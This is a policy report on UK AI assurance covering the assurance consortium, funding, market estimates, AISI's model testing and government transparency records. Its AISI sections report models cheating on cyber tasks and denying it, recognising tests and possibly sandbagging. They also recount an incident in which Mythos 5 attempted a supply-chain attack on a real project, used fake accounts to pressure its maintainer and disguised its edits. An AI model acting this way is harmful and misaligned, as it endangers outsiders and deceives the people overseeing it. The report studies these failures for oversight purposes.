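The remaining remedy is a set of government-backed guidelines on what clients should share. DSIT chose to start with this remedy by asking the consortium to map what assessors need, and said it would later "explore levers" to put the guidelines into practice. Guidelines would help a disorganised vendor but do little about one that wants to hide something. A large buyer, such as a hospital, can also refuse to sign a contract unless the vendor gives an assessor the access needed to answer the buyer's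 questions.

### The consortium so far

DSIT launched the consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the founding members are BCS, UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads an industry advisory group. The founding members include no hospital, bank or other organisation that mainly buys AI, which is a strange omission from a scheme meant to help buyers.

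The consortium is due to produce the following in its first year:

- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it
- a framework of skills and competencies
- requirements on access to information
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' frameworks
- recommendations on how the profession should develop

The consortium does not appear to have published any of these by the end of November 2026. In September, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported a speech by BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, who said the consortium would help "build some of the foundations" of the profession. In November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), written for techUK, described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" but named no finished document from the consortium.

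The first year runs until June 2027, so the work is not late. But according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium's initial term is only one year, so ministers will soon have to decide who maintains the code and runs any register. Now that DSIT no longer exists, it is less clear who will make that decision. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade seems most likely to, because it is responsible for AI adoption and provided the government's keynote speaker for the launch of NPL's new centre in November.

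### An £11 million fund and a £10.5 million contract

DSIT also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI. The first round was to open for applications in spring 2026. In January, however, DSIT signed a contract with NPL to set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which would develop better methods of testing AI and help companies create assurance products. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before VAT for April 2026 to March 2030.

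NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and said it would deliver the fund's objectives. If the fund pays for the centre, the contract uses 95% of the £11 million. With VAT, the contract comes to £12.6 million, which is more than the fund.

The open round probably did not take place in the spring. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November, NPL promised attendees information about "future funding and support opportunities", which would be odd wording if companies had already applied. NPL could still pass some of the money on to companies, since supporting industry is part of its contract. But with so little left in the fund, a large competition would need new money.

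DSIT awarded the contract without competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative to NPL. This is believable, because NPL is the national measurement institute. Concentrating the money there may also be sensible, because a sound way to measure uncertainty can help every assessor, while a grant for a new product mainly helps the company that owns it. But start-ups lost a chance to try ideas that NPL might not think of. In 2024, DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded just over £500,000 to four teams for new approaches to bias audits. At that rate, £11 million would have paid for more than 80 teams.

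The contract sets an undemanding target of at least three research outputs a year, which NPL could meet with papers that no assessor reads. A more useful target would be based on how many assessors adopt each method and whether two assessors who use it on the same system reach the same result.

### How big the market is

The government has promoted assurance as an industry as well as a safeguard. Its officials often quote three figures: 524 companies, £1.01 billion of value added in 2024, and £18.8 billion by 2035. Value added is the worth of what companies produce minus the goods and services they use up producing it. The consultancy Frontier Economics made the 2024 estimates for DSIT.

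DSIT defined assurance companies broadly, including businesses that sell advice, training and help with internal procedures, as well as those that sell tools for testing systems. It left out universities and charities because they do not provide commercial services. AI developers make up 43% of the 524 companies. The 84 specialists contribute £0.36 billion, just over a third of the £1.01 billion total. DSIT acknowledged in the roadmap that third-party providers are a relatively small part of the market, so the total greatly overstates the independent checking that a hospital could buy.

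The roadmap also gives a count of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", which DSIT attributes to its 2024 analysis. The main report of that analysis gives the total as 524, and no combination of its four categories adds up to 161. The smaller count may exclude foreign companies that sell in Britain, but DSIT does not explain the difference. DSIT also concludes that the specialist part of the market grew significantly within two years, because it counted 84 specialists, compared with 17 in a 2023 government study. Some of that increase could come from a more thorough search or from consultancies that started to call their existing work AI assurance.

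Two forecasts of the market's size in 2035 differ widely. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that it could reach £6.53 billion if it grows about as fast as in the previous five years, even if many of its current problems persist. That is growth of about 18% a year from 2024. The roadmap's forecast of £18.8 billion implies about 30% a year, and DSIT made it conditional on removing barriers to the widespread adoption of AI. It therefore mainly forecasts how much AI Britain will use, and cannot be used to estimate what a code of ethics or a measurement centre would add. The statement that launched the consortium used both forecasts, quoting the £18.8 billion, which is nearly 19 times the 2024 figure, alongside techUK's view that the market could grow six-fold.

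The larger forecast looks very optimistic. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the value added of the British AI sector at £11.8 billion that year, and AI assurance was equivalent to about 9% of that. At the same proportion, an assurance market of £18.8 billion would require an AI sector of about £220 billion. The AI sector doubled in size between 2023 and 2024, but few industries grow that fast for a decade.

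### Whether companies will buy assurance without a legal duty

Most of the roadmap's measures would improve the supply of assurance, but they will achieve little if companies do not want to pay for it. DSIT's 2024 research found that most current buyers mainly wanted to protect their reputations, a motive that is weaker for little-known companies.

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) argues that demand is already growing. It says investors ask for evidence of assurance before they put money into a company, insurers consider it when they decide what to cover, and purchasers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. In her September speech, Logan went further and said that organisations were "becoming desperate for assurance". Neither gives figures for how common this is, and both techUK and BCS have an interest in a growing market. Still, commercial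 pressure has a real advantage over a legal duty. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident wants an assessor who finds faults, while a company that buys an audit only to comply with the law may prefer one who does not.

The case for a duty starts from the market failures that Frontier Economics identified. Buyers cannot easily judge an assessor's quality, so they are reluctant to pay for a good one. A vendor that pays for a thorough test receives only part of the benefit, because patients and other hospitals gain too. Uncertainty about the future of AI and a lack of coordination give everybody more reason to wait. Frontier Economics therefore lists incentives to buy assurance among its five policy areas, but none of the roadmap's main actions provides any. Even in defence and security, where mistakes can be deadly, a study summarised in techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market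 in defence and security* (2026) found limits on demand as well as supply.

The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) accepts that assurance can benefit companies by reducing accidents, lawsuits and insurance costs. But the think tank does not want to rely on voluntary demand alone. It recommends a three-year plan for introducing mandatory AI assurance standards, in step with the EU and the United States, and £50 million for prizes and other payments to companies that reach specified technical goals.

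Some evidence suggests that laws create demand for assurance. DSIT cites a study by British regulators suggesting that more British buyers look to foreign laws, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's audit law, when they choose assurance products. But a badly designed duty can achieve little, as in New York, where very few employers published an audit. If Britain imposed a general duty before it had enough competent assessors, companies would probably buy many cheap and flattering reports.

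Voluntary demand for assurance may well be enough where a failure costs the buyer money, or where the buyer is a bank or a hospital that can insist on evidence. It is much less likely to protect people who are not the customer, such as applicants whom a recruitment tool rejects, because the employer that pays for the tool may never notice their loss. The owners of the worst tools also have the least reason to invite an inspection. Parliament could require assurance only in cases like these, once a register of assessors exists. A narrow requirement would need far fewer assessors than a general one, and a regulator could check a reasonable share of their reports.

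## How the AI Security Institute tests advanced models

The government tests advanced AI models itself, through AISI, rather than leaving them to private assessors. Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI looks mainly for dangers to public safety and national security.

### What AISI checks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studies whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether it might act against its users' intentions. It also studies whether safeguards against misuse work and how models persuade people, researches safety cases, and funds outside work. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI act as intended and has £27 million from AISI and its partners.

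AISI tests a model to find out what harm it could do, so a high score is often bad news. In the assurance of everyday systems, such as a hospital's X-ray software, a high score shows that the system does its job. AISI issues no certificates, and a developer may release a model whatever the results. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI writes that it does not want to impose requirements on developers, only to help them agree on good practice that might later become formal standards.

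A hospital that buys a chatbot therefore learns little about it from AISI's tests of the underlying model. AISI might have found that the model is poor at hacking, but that doesn't show whether the chatbot tells patients the right dose.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an American developer plans to release a new model in two months, and AISI wants to know how well the model could break into a company's computer network.

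Testing starts with an agreement on access. AISI has long-running voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI and the developer must agree on which version of the model AISI will receive, for how long, and who may see the results. They also decide whether testers can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and whether they can read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. AISI often gets both, which is far more access than most private assessors can expect.

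AISI then designs tasks to test for the risk. Question-and-answer tests are quick to run, but a model that knows about hacking may not be able to hack. For a more realistic test, AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a protected piece of data (the "flag"), and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through in many steps. The two can give quite different results, because a small improvement on short tasks can produce a large one on long attacks. A model that completes each step of a ten-step attack 90% of the time finishes the whole attack only 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 60% of the time.

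Next, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a step they call elicitation. They vary the instructions, give the model suitable tools and let it work for longer. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that results kept improving up to a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and would have improved further with more. Testing with only one million tokens would have made the model appear much weaker.

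AISI runs its tests in Inspect, software that it wrote and released free of charge in April 2024. Each test has a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the result. In the network test, the model proposes a command, and Inspect runs it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and returns the output. This repeats until the model finds the flag or uses up its budget. The scorer then compares the model's answer with the real flag. When a task has no single right answer, Inspect can use another model to mark it, so AISI has also developed a statistical method for checking how reliable such markers are. Inspect keeps a full transcript, so staff can find out how the model got its score. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect.

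A model's score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Testers can time experts on the same tasks, or compare how well beginners do with and without the model's help. The second method gives better evidence about misuse because it measures what the model adds, but it needs many volunteers and takes several weeks, and a developer about to release a model may not allow that much time.

The analysis must work with small samples because one attempt at a range can take a model hours. If the model completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Ten attempts at one range also provide little evidence about how the model would perform on other networks. In 2025 AISI released HiBayES, a statistical method that accounts for similarities between results from the same task. A newer tool, optstop, allocates further runs to tasks where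 the estimate is still uncertain and stops the others early.

AISI reports its findings to ministers and to the developer, which can then fix problems before release. It also publishes some results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. That is a real achievement, but outsiders cannot tell from the number how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed.

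### Results from 2026

AISI published the results below between April and October 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers.

| Date | What AISI examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Further improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and a large improvement on multi-step attacks |
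| Spring | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish |
| May | The length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone | Doubling every few months, and faster than before |
| July | The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | About as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Attacked outside parties in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |
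| October | Removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models | Effective, but further training may undo it |

The July result may matter most for policy because defenders now have less time between a hacking ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. AISI had measured that gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI can download and test an open-weight model without an agreement, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

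AISI's tests of safeguards have been discouraging. In February 2026 it announced an automated method that could get past the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Such tests help developers fix weaknesses, but they also show that a developer should not rely on one layer of protection.

### What can make a result wrong

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, may not measure what its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Around half were meant to measure something with a vague or contested definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models, so many published rankings may partly reflect chance.

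AISI's cyber ranges have a milder form of this problem. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A clumsy attacker would have scored as well as a stealthy one, and the results do not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. AISI concluded that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

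Models can also cheat by reaching the answer in a way the testers did not intend, such as finding the solution online. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked five models on cyber tasks in July and that all five cheated. Most denied it when asked. Cheating inflates scores, so someone has to read the transcripts before the scores can be trusted.

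Weak elicitation makes models seem less capable than they are. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changed both how capable a model seemed and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A government that tested models under the same low limit every year could badly underestimate progress.

The most difficult problem is that models may recognise a test. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent (a model that can take actions by itself) in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was. Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may attack more freely than it would in the real world if it concludes that its targets are simulated. It may also behave better than usual, or hide an ability (sandbagging), if it concludes that somebody is checking its conduct.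 In 2025, AISI compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, one of AISI's tests put members of the public at risk. The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had connected the agents to the internet so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability.

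In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted the code to a real open-source project on GitHub and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left.

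The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

AISI gave several causes for the agents' misbehaviour. They were pursuing a hard task persistently. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding the task's limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the information they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed their training made this unnecessary.

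### What AISI's investigation found

AISI published a fuller account in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated.

When the record of an agent's task grows too long for the model to read at once, software replaces the older part with a summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

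After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

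Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing a task shapes the conclusion. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The team listed 15 kinds of such invalid arguments. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

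This is fairly persuasive, but the evidence has a weakness that is hard to avoid. The maintainer in the follow-up experiments really was simulated, so a model that detected this could have reached the right conclusion while giving bad reasons for it. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They also had no details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so their explanation of where the behaviour came from is a hypothesis.

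The team built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. In each, a model had a cybersecurity task with a stated target. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
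| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A low rate does not always mean good intentions. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. More capable models that reason like GPT-5.5 might overcome those obstacles. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

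The newer Anthropic models appear to have improved greatly, but they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the change. AISI is more cautious and says it cannot tell. Scenarios that the newer models do not recognise as tests would help to settle the question, as would careful monitoring of what they do in real work.

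Bad reasoning can also mislead the automated monitors that developers increasingly use to read a model's working and flag harmful plans. If the model has wrongly decided that its victim is imaginary, the monitor may treat the plan as harmless. Anthropic concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

### Making the tests safe

No agent broke out of its sandbox, as AISI emphasised, but this is not very reassuring because AISI had given the agents internet access. The maintainer had never agreed to take part in a government experiment. AISI accepted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had failed to revisit that decision as models improved.

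AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by the start of October AISI had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests while they run, and changed how it designs them. It then resumed most of its testing. AISI has also given the transcripts to METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, for an independent review. The review is important because AISI has so far done most of the assessment of its own mistake.

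Other testers have had the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests built by another company. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, so a tester that searches its records and finds nothing may still have missed an incident.

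Safer tests may also be less informative. Cutting an agent off from the internet protects the public, but the agent can more easily tell that a crude imitation of GitHub is fake, and may then behave differently. AISI hopes that finer controls will keep the tests realistic. If it has to choose between safety and realism, it should accept a less certain result, because an institute that endangers the public with its tests will soon lose its access to models and its reputation.

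### Seventeen days without early access

AISI has no legal right to see any model, and this became important in September 2026. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "because they're American companies". The United States had finalised its own voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking ability in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

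Citing Politico, Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies did not object. It adds that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If so, developers may have reasons besides pressure from Washington to limit access.

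On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, a story repeated in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption may have been somewhat longer or shorter. It did little lasting damage, as AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra during those 17 days and on Mythos 5.1 later in October. But a request was enough to interrupt the access AISI's main work depends on, and after a longer delay a model could easily be on sale before AISI has seen it.

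### A law, or international principles first

The Labour government has not introduced a bill to create the binding requirements it announced in 2024. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles to come before a British bill. In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, he committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

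There are good reasons for this order. The leading developers are American and could respond to a demanding British law by releasing their models later in Britain, or not at all. Voluntary access is also unusually generous, and a company that now lets AISI switch off its filters and read a model's chain of thought might give a compulsory inspector only what the law required. The White House's request also suggests that the US government could treat a British law as interference with American companies.

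The September dispute is also the best argument for a law. A legal duty to Britain would have given developers a reason to refuse the White House's request, which a voluntary agreement did not. The duty would also bind companies that never wanted to cooperate, which may be the ones that most need testing. International principles will take time because Britain's presidency has not begun, and countries that sign them can still interpret "independent checks" as loosely as they like.

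A UK law on testing could not solve every problem. If the US government replaced its request with a legal order, a developer would have to break one country's law or the other's. A right to test models before they go on sale in Britain would also not cover models that a company uses only internally, even though AISI now thinks some of the risks appear during development.

While ministers negotiate the compact, Parliament could still pass a narrow bill requiring the few largest developers to give AISI access to their models before releasing them in Britain and to report serious incidents promptly. A separate regulator should enforce these duties so that AISI's researchers can keep working with developers as colleagues. The bill would modestly affect the most advanced work in American laboratories, but Britain's access would no longer depend entirely on goodwill.

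### Whether AISI should help build the domestic market

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and do more for British assurance firms. They propose that Inspect become the industry's standard tool, which would save new firms the cost of writing their own and let staff move easily between employers. They also propose that AISI help define what the government should require of firms that assess AI for critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. UKAS could then check firms against those requirements, and the government would have a list of suppliers it could trust.

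Few private assessors have tested as many models as AISI, or had as much access to them. What AISI has learned about elicitation, cheating and test recognition would help anyone who assesses an AI agent. Government demand would also give firms a reason to invest, which the 2025 roadmap mostly failed to provide.

But most assurance work concerns ordinary products, about which AISI knows less. Its staff can judge whether a model could attack a hospital's network, while a hospital buying X-ray software needs people who understand scanners, patients and clinical trials. NPL's Centre for AI Measurement already has the job of supporting industry, so the two could easily duplicate each other's work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the new role would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. The July incident supports that warning,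 because AISI had too little monitoring even for the tests it was already running.

A limited role makes the most sense for AISI. It could maintain Inspect, publish its methods and advise on requirements for assessing advanced models in critical infrastructure, while NPL and UKAS handle the rest. It should not approve individual firms, because it would then be judging companies that compete for its staff and use its software.

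## How government departments assure the AI they build and buy

AISI's tests of advanced models do not show whether a particular tool works on a government department's own cases, so the department has to find that out itself. Some of the steps in doing so are compulsory, but these mostly require the department to explain or publish something. The general rules set no minimum accuracy for a tool.

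### From business case to live use

Suppose a department wants a tool that reads applications for home-insulation grants and recommends which to approve. The table shows the main steps.

| Stage | What the department does | Compulsory or advised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business case | Compares the tool's costs and benefits with the alternatives | Compulsory | The department's approvals board, and the Treasury for the largest projects |
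| Request to spend | Explains how it will meet the government's transparency standard | Compulsory for high-risk requests | The central digital team |
| Design | Assesses the effects on personal data and equality | Data protection law requires an assessment if the risk is high; equality law requires "due regard" | The department's own specialists; regulators or courts if somebody complains |
| Purchase | Tells bidders what they will have to disclose | Advised | The department's buyers |
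| Testing | Measures accuracy and bias | Advised | Usually the project team or the supplier |
| Pilot and live use | Publishes a transparency record | Compulsory if the tool affects the public | The central team that runs the register |
| Oversight | Reports risks and problems to its audit committee | Advised | The committee, and sometimes the National Audit Office |

The National Audit Office (NAO) examines public spending for Parliament. In May 2026 it published the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI*, which advises audit committees on overseeing AI. It has also promised, in *The NAO’s AI Strategy*, to provide independent assurance over the use of AI in public services. But the NAO cannot examine every tool, so staff in the department that wants to use a tool do most of the checking.

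Those people may not have the necessary skills. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending, found that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. It also found that 21 of the government's 72 riskiest outdated computer systems had no funding for repairs. If the grants department keeps its past decisions in such a system, it may struggle to assemble a reliable set of test cases.

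Progress since then has been slow. In May 2026, DSIT told the committee that it had completed its update on digital skills but had postponed from January to autumn a method for measuring the cost of outdated systems, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies fill in to tell the public about an algorithmic tool. The government launched it in November 2021 and made it compulsory for departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the duty to other central bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public. Local councils can choose whether to take part.

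A body must publish a record if its tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if the tool interacts with the public directly. The duty starts at the pilot stage. The same software may need a record for one use but not for another. A department that uses text recognition to digitise old archives doesn't need a record, but one that uses it on application forms probably does, because an applicant with unusual handwriting could lose out. A department also doesn't need a record when a civil servant uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise an internal meeting.

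A record begins with a short description for the general public. A second, more detailed tier covers five subjects:

- Responsibility: the team, the senior person accountable for the tool, and any outside suppliers.
- Purpose: what the tool is for, its expected benefits and the alternatives the body considered.
- Decisions: how staff use the output, what training they receive and how people can appeal.
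- Technology and data: the models, their performance, and the data behind them.
- Risks: possible harms, what the body is doing about them, and its impact assessments.

The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), estimates that writing a record takes three to five hours once the team has the information. It illustrates the template with an imaginary council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year. The council checks whether children get their preferred schools at similar rates whatever their sex or religion, and adjusts the model if the parity score falls below 0.85. It also holds data on disability but sets no threshold for it. A real council could also omit a disability threshold and still fill in every field, because the guidance lets each team choose its own metrics.

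Bodies can withhold information on the same grounds as under freedom of information law, such as national security. They can also be vague about details that would help people cheat a fraud check. Commercial secrecy is another possible ground, but the policy warns against using it too broadly and says companies selling to government should be comfortable with this level of openness.

### How many records exist, and how many should

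The register was nearly empty for its first three years. It held 33 records in January 2025, and the Public Accounts Committee cited that figure in March when it complained about slow progress. The total reached 59 by May, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

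Even ministers have given inconsistent totals. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament in July 2025 that there were over 70 records, but four months later Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, said there were "over 36". The lower figure was probably out of date.

Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that departments have no single mandatory system for counting the AI tools they use, so nobody can say what share of the total the register's 136 records represent. The best available count is an old one from the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), for which public bodies reported 74 uses of AI already in operation. Some of those uses would not need a record, but many newer tools and pilots would. The register also covers algorithms that are not AI, so its 136 records do not mean that the government has disclosed more AI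 than it had in 2024.

Departments met an official target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. The target left out the departments' associated public bodies, every tool adopted after March 2025, and any tool a department had failed to identify, so the records don't give the "full picture" of algorithms in central government services that Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* claims. DSIT and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had the most records in Tesseract's count, with only six each. The Money and Pensions Service, which gives free financial guidance, had five, at least as many as the Home Office or the tax authority. The counts therefore probably reflect how diligently a body reports as well as how much AI it uses.

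Enforcement depends mainly on funding. Murray told Parliament that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funds for a relevant tool. The official instructions in *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) are softer: a team that will not commit to publishing must explain why, but is not automatically rejected. A team that builds a tool with its existing staff and budget may not need to request funds. A published list of refusals and exemptions would show whether the rule is enforced.

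### What one record tells a claimant

DWP's record for *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* covers a tool for processing claims for a benefit paid to people whose disability or illness limits their work. Claimants describe their medical conditions in their own words on an online form. Staff must match each description to a condition on the department's list, and the tool suggests the closest match.

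A claimant can learn from the record that DWP uses AI on the form, what the tool does and why. DWP also says that staff do not "simply accept the result", according to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*. The department publishes a measure of performance too, which is more than many private companies do. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports that the tool predicts the right match 87% of the time.

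The 87% average could hide much worse results for rare conditions, or for people who misspell a diagnosis. It also measures only the tool, while the result for a claimant depends on both the tool and the member of staff. If staff corrected nine out of ten wrong suggestions, about 1 match in 100 would still be wrong. If they corrected only half, 6 or 7 in 100 would be. DWP could measure the actual error rate by having a second person recheck a random sample of finished cases.

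Claimants also cannot use the record to find out what happened in their own case, because the standard describes tools rather than individual decisions. A claimant who suspects a mistake has to ask DWP which condition it recorded.

Few claimants will read these records. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data argues in Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that charities and other specialists can read them and explain them to the public. This is a reasonable defence of the register if the records contain enough information for a specialist to find a problem.

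### The AI Playbook and advice on testing

The government's main advice on AI to its own staff is the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. Its ten principles include understanding the limits of AI, keeping meaningful human control, choosing the right tool for the job, involving commercial colleagues from the start, and having the right assurance in place.

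The Playbook calls for the most testing where a person cannot check each output. For example, staff cannot read every answer from a chatbot on a department's website before the public does, so the team should test the product fully before launch and check it regularly afterwards. The Playbook lets the team decide how many wrong answers are acceptable.

A separate guide from the government's Evaluation Taskforce covers impact, meaning whether a tool improves the service. A tool can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, the grants tool might agree with experienced staff on 95% of past applications but save no time, because staff still read every application in full.

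For the grants tool, a sensible team would first decide what level of error it could accept. It would then take perhaps 1,000 past applications, have two experienced officers agree on the right decision for each, and compare the tool's recommendations with theirs, overall and by group. Finally, it would run a pilot with staff to see how often they noticed the tool's mistakes. The Playbook allows all this but does not require it, so a team in a hurry could instead try a few dozen easy cases and report that it had tested the tool.

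Departments also need to learn from each other's tests. The Public Accounts Committee found in 2025 that DSIT had no systematic way to collect lessons from pilots. The government has since set up an AI Knowledge Hub, where departments can share code and performance figures. The hub would be more useful if departments also reported failed pilots, since another department may be about to buy the same product.

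### The Ministry of Defence's stricter rules

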